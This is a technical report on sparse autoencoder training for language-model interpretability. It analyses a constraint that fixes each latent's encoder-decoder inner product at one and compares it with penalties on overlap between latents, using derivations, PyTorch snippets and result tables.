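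The sparsity penalty weights each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector. Aligned training still needs this weighting, or unit-length decoder vectors, because multiplying a latent's encoder vector by a positive constant and dividing its decoder vector by the same constant leaves its alignment score at 1.

Building the encoder takes about three multiplications per encoder weight. The two matrix products in a forward pass take 4,096 per weight at Brzozowski and Chung's batch size of 2,048, so building the encoder adds less than 0.1% to that arithmetic. It also requires memory for one more $m \times n$ matrix, which is about 0.6 GB in 32-bit precision for 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Brzozowski and Chung report that a full run takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

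Computing the alignment scores after a few steps can catch bugs, since every score should equal 1 up to rounding error. The formula divides by $\|u\|^2$, so it becomes numerically unstable when a decoder vector is very short and fails when its length is zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the division by zero, but then the inner product is no longer exactly 1. Keeping the decoder vectors at unit length avoids the problem and simplifies the formula to $v = z + (1 - u \cdot z)\,u$.

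#### Choosing the starting weights

Initialising `A` to zero is simple and makes every encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, much like tied initialisation. Initialising `A` to the transpose of `W_dec` gives the same encoder, because the formula removes the component of $z$ parallel to $u$.

With either choice, reconstructions at the start of training can be far too large, because each active latent adds the full component of the input along its own direction. If the decoder directions are random and the biases are zero, about half the latents are active on any input, and their contributions sum to roughly $m/(2n)$ times the input, or about 14 times for 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

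Anthropic ran into a milder form of this problem with its April 2024 recipe, where the initial loss grew with dictionary size. That recipe starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and gives decoder vectors a length of around 0.1, so alignment scores start at about 0.01 and the factor of 14 becomes 0.14. Short decoder vectors don't help in aligned training, because the encoder vectors lengthen to compensate. Starting with negative biases reduces the number of latents that fire, and TopK limits that number directly.

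### TopK and BatchTopK

Brzozowski and Chung apply the same constraint to TopK and BatchTopK, without the sparsity penalty. If decoder lengths are free, however, rescaling a single latent can still change its rank and therefore which latents TopK keeps.

A library from the research group OpenMOSS has an option that fixes this in ordinary SAEs. It multiplies each value by the decoder length before the selection and restores the original scale afterwards. The same change works here:

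```python
pre = torch.relu(x @ W_enc.T + b_enc)
score = pre * W_dec.norm(dim=0)
idx = score.topk(k, dim=1).indices
f = pre * torch.zeros_like(pre).scatter(1, idx, 1.0)
```

This makes the selection independent of how a latent's scale is split between encoder and decoder. For BatchTopK, we rank these scores across the whole batch, and the fixed threshold used after training should also apply to them.

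### Saving an ordinary SAE

After training, we compute the encoder one last time, save it and discard `A`. The result has the same format as any other SAE, so existing tools can load it without knowing how we trained it. We can also convert the decoder vectors to unit length:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    W_enc = aligned_encoder(A, W_dec)
    length = W_dec.norm(dim=0)
    W_enc *= length[:, None]
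    b_enc *= length
    W_dec /= length
```

The alignment scores stay at 1 because each encoder vector is multiplied by the same number that divides its decoder vector. When the decoder vectors have length 1, the weighted scores equal the activations, so a BatchTopK threshold stays the same.

Folding training-time steps into the final weights is standard practice. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of open SAEs, divides the activations by a constant $C$ and subtracts the decoder bias before encoding. Users of the finished SAEs need neither step, because the release replaces the biases with

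$$b'^{enc} = C\,b^{enc} - C\,W^{enc}b^{dec}, \qquad b'^{dec} = C\,b^{dec}$$

and multiplies the activation thresholds by $C$. The encoder and decoder matrices don't change, so the same conversion leaves an aligned SAE aligned.

### Fixing one coordinate of the free vector

Since adding a multiple of $u$ to $z$ doesn't change $v$, each row of `A` contains one more number than necessary. Brzozowski and Chung remove it by fixing the last coordinate of every $z$ at zero. This usually loses nothing, because subtracting $(z_n/u_n)\,u$ from any $z$ makes its last coordinate zero without changing $v$. For example, subtracting $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ from (1.6, 0.8) gives (1, 0), and both give $v = (1.24, 0.32)$. Their code stores $n - 1$ numbers per latent and appends the zero. They call the stored matrix the encoder's orthogonal part, although its rows aren't generally orthogonal to the decoder vectors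 until the formula projects them.

They describe the reduced SAE as able to reach the same weights as before, but it can do so only if $u_n$ isn't zero. Latent 1 of the toy SAE has decoder vector (1, 0). With $z = (s, 0)$, the formula gives $v = (1, 0)$ for every $s$, so the latent can't reach its correct encoder vector of (1, −0.75).

When $u_n$ is small but not zero, every encoder vector is reachable in theory, but $z$ has to move very far to reach some of them. With $u = (1, 0.01)$, $z = (1, 0)$ gives $v = (1, 0)$. To tilt the encoder vector to about (0.99, 1), $z$ has to move to (−99, 0). With a free last coordinate, the same tilt needs a move of about 1. Brzozowski and Chung train on 50 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 24,400 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so $z$ could move by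 only about 7 in the whole run.

In $n$ dimensions, one direction on the hyperplane is hard to reach in this way, and it mostly involves the last coordinate of $v$. Moving $v$ by 1 in that direction takes a change in $z$ of length $\|u\|/|u_n|$. For a random decoder direction on Gemma 2 2B, this length is typically about 48, but for the roughly 0.8% of random directions whose last coordinate is less than a hundredth of the typical size, it exceeds 4,800. The other directions on the hyperplane aren't affected, so the damage is probably small. But the method removes only one parameter per latent, or about 0.02% of the total, so I would keep the full matrix.

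### What "no extra hyperparameters" covers

Brzozowski and Chung call the method parameter-free because the constraint adds no coefficient to tune. Many other remedies for dead latents add one. For example, Anthropic's January 2025 recipe includes a small penalty on latents that don't fire, with a coefficient of 0.000003. Anthropic found this penalty extremely helpful.

Fixing the inner product at one still leaves the usual hyperparameters to choose. In Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to a widely used SAE library, the example configuration for BatchTopK sets the number of active latents $k$ and the dictionary size. A ReLU SAE needs a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ instead of $k$. Brzozowski and Chung train dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and, for ReLU, try four values of $\lambda$ between 0.025 and 0.07. They raise the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps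 and lower it during the last 20% of training, and they increase $\lambda$ gradually over the first 5,000 steps.

A value of $\lambda$ that suits an ordinary SAE may produce a different L0 in aligned training, so it's safer to search for $\lambda$ again. The target of 1 for the inner product is also a choice, since a latent with a negative bias may need a somewhat higher value. The method uses the same target for every latent to avoid tuning it.

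### Why transcoders need a different constraint

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) trains one to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace computations through the layer. The encoder and decoder vectors then belong to different spaces, which rules out weight tying. This is also a problem for aligned training, because there is no longer a reason for the vectors' inner product to be 1. We can still compute it, since both vectors usually have $n$ entries.

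The one-latent model shows why the argument fails for transcoders. Suppose an input $x = \alpha p$ contains a pattern $p$ at strength $\alpha$, and the MLP turns it into $\alpha d$. The latent has to fire at $\alpha$, which requires $e \cdot p = 1$. In an SAE the output is the input, so $p = d$ and the condition becomes $e \cdot d = 1$. In a transcoder, $p$ and $d$ can be unrelated, so the correct constraint involves $p$, which isn't one of the transcoder's parameters.

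For example, suppose an MLP copies the first coordinate of its input into the second coordinate of its output and ignores everything else. It maps (3, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 3) to (0, 0). A transcoder can reproduce this for positive inputs with one latent whose encoder vector is (1, 0) and whose decoder vector is (0, 1). The alignment score is 0, which was a fault in the swapped pair but is correct here. If the score is forced to 1 and the decoder vector stays the same, the encoder vector must have the form $(s, 1)$. With $s = 1$, the latent still handles (3, 0) correctly, but on (0, 3) it outputs (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), a squared error of 9.

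Dunefsky and colleagues use inner products between encoder and decoder vectors from different layers. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later latent is its activation times the inner product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. On that reading, an alignment score of 1 within one transcoder would mean that each latent's output could fully trigger the same latent if the model applied the layer again, and an MLP need not have this property.

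*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the transcoder's task as finding keys, which determine from the input what fires, and values, which produce the output. Researchers who train transcoders often drop tied initialisation for the same reason. *Gemma Scope* doesn't initialise its transcoder encoders to the transpose of the decoders, because the input and output spaces differ, and Anthropic's recipe draws the two matrices independently whenever the input and target differ. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, start transcoder decoders at zero, so the aligned formula would divide by zero on the first step.

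At least one paper, *DifFRACT* (2026), is an exception. It trains transcoders on an image-generating diffusion model and starts each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. But training can undo a poor starting point, unlike a constraint that holds at every step.

The one-latent argument requires a latent to read the same activations that it reconstructs. An SAE trained on MLP outputs meets this condition, since its input is also its target. Models that span several layers can meet it in part. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train crosscoders, SAE variants in which each latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. For such a latent, the argument applies to the part of the decoder vector that writes to the layer it reads. Aligned training could fix the inner product between the encoder vector and that part at 1, and leave the parts for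 later layers unconstrained.

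## What a unit inner product rules out and what it still allows

Brzozowski and Chung derive the target of 1 from a model with one latent and then test aligned training by experiment, but they don't work out which faults the constraint excludes. The small calculations below do this, and they are original to this report except where a source is cited.

### The scale symmetry survives, but some functions don't

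Rescaling a latent doesn't change its alignment score, so the constraint doesn't remove the scale symmetry. For the same reason, rescaling can't raise a latent's score from 0.5 to 1.

Unlike a unit inner product, unit-length decoder vectors remove the scaling symmetry without limiting what the SAE can compute. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that fixing the decoder lengths gives the same optimal solutions, up to scaling, as weighting the penalty by those lengths. A unit inner product can change the optimal solutions because it rules out latents that have no aligned equivalent.

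When the input to an active latent moves by a small step $v$, the latent's contribution to the reconstruction changes by $(e \cdot v)\,d$. This change equals the matrix $d\,e^\top$ times $v$, and the matrix's diagonal entries sum to $e \cdot d$, the alignment score. The score therefore depends only on the function the latent computes, so two live latents with different scores compute different functions.

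Even with more latents, an aligned SAE can't always match an unconstrained one. Suppose an SAE has one latent with $d = (1, 0)$ and $e = (0.5, 0)$, and no biases. It returns half of the input's first coordinate when that coordinate is positive, and zero otherwise. The trace of its Jacobian jumps from 0 to 0.5 as the first coordinate becomes positive. In an aligned ReLU SAE, each latent adds exactly 1 to the trace when it switches on and subtracts exactly 1 when it switches off, so the trace can only jump by whole numbers. No aligned ReLU SAE of any size can therefore compute this function on all inputs.

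Brzozowski and Chung write that an aligned SAE has slightly fewer parameters than a standard one "while expressing the same space of reachable weights". The quoted claim is wrong as a comparison with a standard SAE. It is nearly right only as a description of the effect of fixing the last coordinate of the free vectors at zero. When explaining why the method might make dictionaries more stable, they correctly say that the constraint shrinks the set of reachable weights.

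#### One dimension out of 4,608

On Gemma 2 2B, each latent has 2,304 encoder weights and 2,304 decoder weights. Requiring their inner product to be 1 removes one of these 4,608 degrees of freedom. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, which has about 302 million weights, the constraint removes 65,536 degrees of freedom, while weight tying removes 151 million.

A count like this is a poor measure of how strong a constraint is. The inner product of two random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so a value of 1 is 48 standard deviations from the mean. Removing one dimension can therefore exclude almost every pair of vectors that would occur by chance. But the count does mean that the method can't work by making the SAE smaller, so any benefit has to come from the particular solutions the constraint excludes and from how it changes the gradients.

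A unit inner product rules out any angle of 90° or more between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, because the inner product is positive. It therefore rules out the swapped pair. Angles just below 90° are still possible. If the decoder vector has length 1, the cosine is $1/\|e\|$, so a long encoder vector can be nearly perpendicular to the decoder vector. For example, $e = (1, 100)$ and $d = (1, 0)$ have an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 0.01. This latent fires at 10 on the input (0, 0.1), which has no component along its decoder vector. Only the loss discourages such a latent.

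### Dead latents

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so an aligned latent always satisfies

$$\|e_i\|\,\|d_i\| \geq 1$$

Neither the encoder vector nor the decoder vector can shrink to zero while the other stays bounded. For example, if the decoder vector has length 0.01, the encoder vector must have a length of at least 100.

A unit inner product rules out the collapse that Jedryszek and Crook saw when they added a penalty on the squared weights to a TopK SAE. In an aligned SAE, the squared lengths of a latent's two vectors sum to at least 2, and the sum is exactly 2 only when both vectors have length 1 and point the same way. The same penalty would therefore pull an aligned latent towards tied weights instead of towards zero.

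A latent can satisfy the constraint and still be dead, because the constraint doesn't involve the bias. For example, a latent with $e = d = (1, 0)$ and a bias of −5 never fires if the first coordinate of the input is always below 5.

The bias doesn't even have to be negative. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a latent's value before the ReLU into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. With zero biases and an average activation vector $\mu$, this is

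$$e_i \cdot x = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If the first term is negative enough, the total is never above zero for any input. Suppose the inputs are $(10, y)$ with $y$ between −1 and 1, and a latent has $e = d = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and zero bias. Its value is $-6 + 0.8y$, which is always negative, so the latent is dead even though its alignment score is 1.

Simon and colleagues derive how many latents should start out dead for this reason. They write $\gamma$ for the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly oriented encoder vectors and 100,000 test inputs, the expected share is

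$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is about one in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value they found in the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is about 39%. Aligned training should start with the same share, because with the free vectors at zero, each encoder vector is parallel to a randomly oriented decoder vector.

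Subtracting the average activation before encoding removes the constant term, and Simon and colleagues found that this eliminated the dead latents the term caused. The problem was worst in protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so the problem may matter less for the models Brzozowski and Chung used to test their method.

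#### How the constraint might still help

A latent survives more easily if firing reduces the reconstruction error. Take a latent with a unit-length decoder vector $d$ and no bias, and suppose no other latent is active. When it fires at $f$, the squared error changes by

$$\|x - f d\|^2 - \|x\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot x)$$

The latent reduces the error only if $d \cdot x$ is more than half of $f$. In aligned training, $e = d + w$, where $w$ is the tilt perpendicular to $d$, so $f = d \cdot x + w \cdot x$. The latent therefore reduces the error when $d \cdot x$ is larger than $w \cdot x$, meaning that more of its activation comes from $d$ than from the tilt.

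If the encoder starts parallel to the decoder, $w$ is zero and this holds on every input that makes the latent fire. For an ordinary latent whose encoder and decoder are perpendicular, $d \cdot x$ contributes nothing to the activation, so firing helps only if the input happens to contain the decoder direction. Aligned latents therefore have a better start, but tied initialisation gives ordinary latents the same one. Only the aligned latents are guaranteed to keep their full response to $d$ throughout training, although the response to $w$ can still outweigh it as the encoder tilts away from the decoder.

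#### A blended latent beside a dead one

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an ordinary SAE can get stuck. The data contain two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never appear together. The SAE has two latents and no biases. The first latent has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder vector (½, ½), so it fires on either feature and outputs their average. The second latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both zero.

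The error is 0.5 on each feature. Tang and colleagues show that this solution is a partial optimum, meaning that a small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss. A perfect solution exists, with one latent per feature.

The blended latent has an inner product of ½ + ½ = 1, so it satisfies the constraint. The all-zero latent doesn't, but we can replace it with a latent that has encoder vector (−1, −1) and decoder vector (−½, −½), which also has an inner product of 1 and is inactive on both features. The resulting aligned SAE computes the same outputs on the data as before, and none of its weights receives a gradient. Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't rule out the blended latent either, because we can rescale it to use (0.71, 0.71) for both vectors.

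### Duplicate latents

Suppose a feature points along (1, 0), and an ordinary SAE represents it with two identical latents. Both have the decoder vector (1, 0) and the encoder vector (0.5, 0), so their alignment scores are 0.5. On the input (2, 0) they compare with other choices as follows:

| Latents | Alignment scores | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
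| One | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Two, ordinary | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Two, ordinary | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 1.4 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Two, aligned | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The first three rows have the same loss under an L1 penalty. An ordinary SAE can split a feature among two or more latents in any proportion, and using a single latent would not lower the loss. TopK discourages splitting because every copy uses up one of the $k$ places.

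Aligned duplicates are the clearest case of a fault that the constraint rules out. Together they reconstruct the feature at twice its size, which gives a squared error of 4, the same as leaving the feature out. They also incur twice the penalty.

For the aligned pair, the usual gradient of the squared error is (8, 0) for each encoder and decoder vector, so training an ordinary SAE would shorten them all. In aligned training, the projection removes the whole encoder gradient because it is parallel to the decoder vector, and the extra term in the decoder's gradient cancels the decoder's usual gradient. Only these latents' biases still receive a gradient, and training lowers them.

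Lower biases can correct the duplicates' reconstruction if the feature always has the same strength. At a strength of 2 and a bias of −1, each latent fires at 2 − 1 = 1 and the reconstruction is exact. If the strength rises to 3, each fires at 2 and the pair reconstructs (3, 0) as (4, 0), with a squared error of 1. Duplicates with lower biases therefore still produce errors for features that vary in strength. Real duplicates also differ slightly from each other and receive inputs that contain other features, so their encoder vectors can come to point in different directions.

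#### Dividing the inputs

Tilting offers a way to keep both latents without any error. Add two perpendicular context features along the second and third axes, and suppose the first feature always appears with one of them, at equal strength. The inputs are $(s, s, 0)$ and $(s, 0, s)$. Two latents can both have the decoder vector (1, 0, 0), with these encoder vectors:

$$e_1 = (1, 0, -1), \qquad e_2 = (1, -1, 0)$$

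Both alignment scores are 1. Only the first latent fires on $(s, s, 0)$ and only the second fires on $(s, 0, s)$, each with activation $s$. If other latents reconstruct the context features, the reconstruction is perfect at every strength, and the loss is the same as with one latent for the feature. The pair fails only when the feature appears with neither context, because then both latents fire.

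The constraint therefore rules out duplicates that fire together, but not duplicates that fire on different inputs. To find duplicates, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity. They suggest using statistics on which latents fire together as additional evidence, since duplicates tend to do so. This second check would miss the pair above, so decoder cosine similarity is the safer test for an aligned SAE.

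Two latents can also share a line by pointing in opposite directions. With $e_1 = d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = d_2 = (-1, 0)$, one latent handles positive values and the other negative ones. Both meet the constraint, which is desirable here. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Most of those that fired on more than 30% had a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors were both nearly opposite to their own. When the researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents formed, which suggests that these latents reflect something in the language model.

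Such pairs are also useful in theory. Dorrell proves that for data along a single line, some optimal solution needs at most two active latents, which point in opposite directions if there are two. In the limit of a weak penalty, a variable that is active less than half the time needs only one latent. A unit inner product allows both arrangements.

It is less clear how many exact duplicates ordinary training produces. Sun and colleagues didn't observe nearly identical pairs among their latents. They studied dense latents, so duplicates may be more common elsewhere in the dictionary, but I wouldn't assume that removing duplicates accounts for much of the method's effect.

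### Absorption

We can put Chanin and colleagues' absorption weights into the alignment score, with $f_1$ as the general feature, $f_2$ as the specific one and $\delta$ as the degree of absorption:

$$a_{general} = (f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot f_1 = 1 - \delta \times 0 = 1$$

$$a_{specific} = f_2 \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1) = 1 + \delta \times 0 = 1$$

Both scores are 1 for every $\delta$, from no absorption to full absorption. The constraint allows all of these solutions, and the sparsity penalty still favours the ones with more absorption.

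The parameterisation also doesn't prevent absorption. To get the weights above, the general latent needs the free vector $z = -\delta f_2$ and the specific latent needs $z = -\delta f_1$. Training can start with both free vectors at zero and move steadily towards full absorption. The general latent's free vector moves perpendicular to its decoder vector $f_1$, so the projection doesn't affect it.

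Weight tying blocks these particular solutions, but aligned training allows them because the encoder direction can differ from the decoder direction. That freedom also lets an aligned latent cancel crosstalk from neighbouring latents.

Dorrell gives a reason to expect absorption whenever the encoder allows it. The work assumes that each latent's activations can take their best values without being restricted by an encoder, and derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. Under these conditions, no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another is active. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both be faithful latents, because "labrador" would fire only where "dog" does. Absorption satisfies the condition by stopping the "dog" latent from firing on labradors, so the two are never active together.

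Dorrell then checked the condition on 14 million pairs of latents in an ordinarily trained SAE on GPT-2 Small and found no violations. The test covered only one SAE and couldn't show whether a particular latent had absorbed another. Still, if absorption is a property of the objective, a constraint can prevent it only by excluding the absorbing weights or changing the objective, and a unit inner product does neither.

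### What a bias does to the target of one

The argument for a score of exactly 1 assumes that the latent has no bias. For a feature of strength 1 and a bias of −0.2, the one-latent formula $a = 1 - b/\alpha$ gives a score of 1.2. With a score of 1, the latent fires at 0.8 and leaves a squared error of 0.04. Lengthening the decoder vector doesn't fix this, because the constraint reduces the encoder's response in proportion. With a decoder vector of length $L$ and a bias $b$, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as $1 + bL$, which equals 1 only when the bias is zero.

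However, a score of 1.2 is exact at only one strength. At strength 3 it gives 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4, with a squared error of 0.16, while a score of 1 gives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, with a squared error of 0.04. For a feature that takes several strengths, only a score of 1 with a zero bias is exact at all of them.

With an L1 penalty, exact reconstruction isn't the best solution anyway. For a feature of strength $s$ and a unit-length decoder vector, the loss at an activation of $f$ is

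$$(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and it is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. A latent with a score of 1 and a bias of $-\lambda/2$ produces this activation at every strength above $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the best bias is −0.2, the value in the example. At strength 1, the aligned latent has a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.4 for the latent that reconstructs the feature exactly.

This is a better argument for a target of 1 than the toy model, because it includes a bias and a penalty. It also shows that aligned training doesn't remove shrinkage. The latent still underestimates the feature by $\lambda/2$, because of its bias rather than a low alignment score. But the argument covers only one feature, with no noise or neighbouring features. A latent that uses a more negative bias to suppress crosstalk may need a score above 1 to reconstruct its feature accurately at typical strengths.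 An SAE trained with TopK also has no L1 penalty to justify the shortfall.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for scores of 1 with more than one feature. It studies tied SAEs with no biases and no sparsity penalty. If features are extremely sparse and no two of them have a positive inner product, the transpose of the true feature matrix is an optimal encoder, which gives every unit-length feature a score of 1. The condition on inner products matters because it ensures that when only one feature is present, the latents for other features get values of zero or below, which the ReLU removes. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 break this condition, and a tied encoder then produces crosstalk.

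Even with scores of 1 and no biases, activations can be too small when features overlap. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The second and third partly cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2), and the activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest but has a smaller activation than the first, and the third isn't detected at all. The reconstruction is still perfect, so minimizing the loss doesn't correct these activations.

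### Comparing the constraints

The table applies to a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B. "Unit-length decoder" doesn't constrain the encoder vectors. If they also have length 1, the alignment score is a cosine and can't exceed 1, which rules out a score of 1.2. "Full tying" uses unit-length vectors, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

| | No constraint | Unit-length decoder | Unit inner product | Full tying |
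|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight dimensions removed per latent, out of 4,608 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,305 |
| Scale symmetry | Remains | Removed | Remains | Removed |
| Ways for a latent to die | Either vector shrinks to zero, or the latent's value stays negative | Encoder vector shrinks to zero, or the latent's value stays negative | The latent's value stays negative | The latent's value stays negative |
| Identical latents sharing a feature, without biases | Possible in any proportion | Possible in any proportion | Excluded | Excluded |
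| Latents with the same decoder vector that take turns | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| Absorption with the δ-weights | Possible | Possible after rescaling | Possible | Excluded for δ above 0 |
| Reconstruction of a feature of strength 1 with a bias of −0.2 | Exact, at a score of 1.2 | Exact, at a score of 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

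## Limiting overlap between different latents

A unit inner product constrains each latent separately, so two latents with the same decoder vector can still take turns representing one feature. To catch such pairs, we have to compare latents with each other. One way is to multiply the whole encoder by the whole decoder:

$$M = W^{enc}W^{dec}, \qquad M_{ij} = e_i \cdot d_j$$

The diagonal of this $m \times m$ matrix holds the alignment scores. The off-diagonal entries measure crosstalk: while latent $i$ is active, adding $t\,d_j$ to the input changes its activation by $t\,M_{ij}$. For latents 1 and 2 of the toy SAE, and for the two latents that take turns, the matrices are:

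$$\text{offset: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{tied: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{taking turns: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All six alignment scores are 1, so only the off-diagonal entries differ.

### Penalising the off-diagonal entries

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalise these entries directly. Their SAE has two levels. Each top-level latent, such as one for dogs, has a small SAE of its own for more specific concepts, such as breeds. For the top level only, they add a bi-orthogonality penalty to the loss:

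$$\lambda\,\frac{\|M - \mathrm{diag}(M)\|_F}{m^2 - m}$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(M)$ keeps only the diagonal of $M$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty pushes each encoder vector to be orthogonal to every other latent's decoder vector, without constraining the alignment scores.

To see what this means, feed the SAE's output back into its encoder. Ignoring biases, latent $i$ now gets the value

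$$\sum_j M_{ij} f_j = a_i f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} f_j$$

If the off-diagonal entries are zero, a latent's activation after re-encoding the SAE's output depends only on its own earlier activation. If the alignment score is also 1, the two activations are the same. They differ in the tied toy SAE. On the input (1, 0), its activations are 1 and 0.6, and re-encoding its output gives 1.36 and 1.2, so the second latent's false activation doubles. The offset encoder gives 1 and 0 both times.

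Muchane and colleagues wanted the penalty to discourage redundant latents, such as several for "dog", but they aren't sure that it does. They compared SAEs with and without it on the vectors that Gemma 2 2B uses to score output tokens, and judged by inspection that interpretability didn't depend on it. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead latents. It plausibly does this because it depends directly on the weights, so a dead latent still receives a gradient from it.

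Their coefficient of 0.1 is hard to reuse. With 16,384 latents and unit-length vectors in random directions, the formula as printed gives a penalty of about 0.0000001 after multiplying by the coefficient. By comparison, an SAE that always outputs zero has a reconstruction error of 1 on their inputs, which have length 1. Anyone copying the method should measure the size of the penalty first.

The penalty also misses absorption. With $f_1$ as the general feature, $f_2$ as the specific one and $\delta$ as the degree of absorption, the off-diagonal entries of the earlier absorption example are

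$$(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0, \qquad f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$$

They are zero for every $\delta$. The hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than an ordinary one, but this calculation suggests that the reduction comes from its two-level design.

### Why some overlap has to remain

With more latents than dimensions, some decoder vectors have to overlap. Similarly, the rank of $M$ can't exceed $n$, while a diagonal matrix with $m$ nonzero entries has rank $m$. The bi-orthogonality penalty can therefore reach zero only if at least $m - n$ alignment scores are zero. For 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, that is 96% of the scores.

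Fixing every alignment score at 1 closes this escape route, but then crosstalk can't vanish. The root-mean-square off-diagonal entry is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

which is 0.0205 for the same dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the Welch bounds, a classical result that gives the same minimum for the inner products between unit-length decoder vectors. Random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0208, so they are already almost as orthogonal as possible on average. A penalty on overlap can help only by separating the few pairs that overlap far more than random ones.

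Using an inner product that corrects for how the dictionary's vectors are spread out, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that strict orthogonality is unattainable, but that sparsity makes the vectors approximately orthogonal.

### Pushing decoder vectors apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, target those few pairs. For each latent, they find the other latent with the most similar decoder vector and penalise the square of that cosine similarity:

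$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big(\max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing all 65,536 decoder vectors would require a matrix of 4.3 billion similarities, or 17 GB in 32-bit precision. Korznikov and colleagues instead shuffle the latents at each step, divide them into chunks of 8,192, and search for the nearest neighbour within each chunk. Any given pair lands in the same chunk about once in eight steps, and the cost grows linearly with the dictionary. In PyTorch:

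```python
def overlap_penalty(W_dec, chunk=8192):
    D = W_dec / W_dec.norm(dim=0).clamp_min(1e-8)
    order = torch.randperm(D.shape[1], device=D.device)
    losses = []
    for idx in order.split(chunk):
        C = D[:, idx]
        eye = torch.eye(len(idx), device=D.device)
        cos = C.T @ C - 2 * eye
        losses.append(cos.max(dim=1).values.pow(2).mean())
    return torch.stack(losses).mean()
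```

Subtracting twice the identity sets each vector's similarity with itself to −1, so the maximum ignores it.

Unlike the bi-orthogonality penalty, this penalty discourages absorption. The decoder vectors $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$ have a cosine of $\delta/\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which rises from 0 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. But a small $\delta$ adds almost nothing to the loss through this penalty, which grows with $\delta^2$, while the reduction in an L1 penalty grows with $\delta$. So if the autoencoder is also trained with an L1 penalty, we should expect less absorption, but still some.

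Korznikov and colleagues added the penalty to BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, it reduced absorption by 65%. They also tested layer 20 of two models at the same L0:

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
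| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

Absorption fell by more than half on both models, while explained variance fell by 0.007. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had even less absorption (0.015 and 0.022) but lost 0.03 to 0.05 in explained variance.

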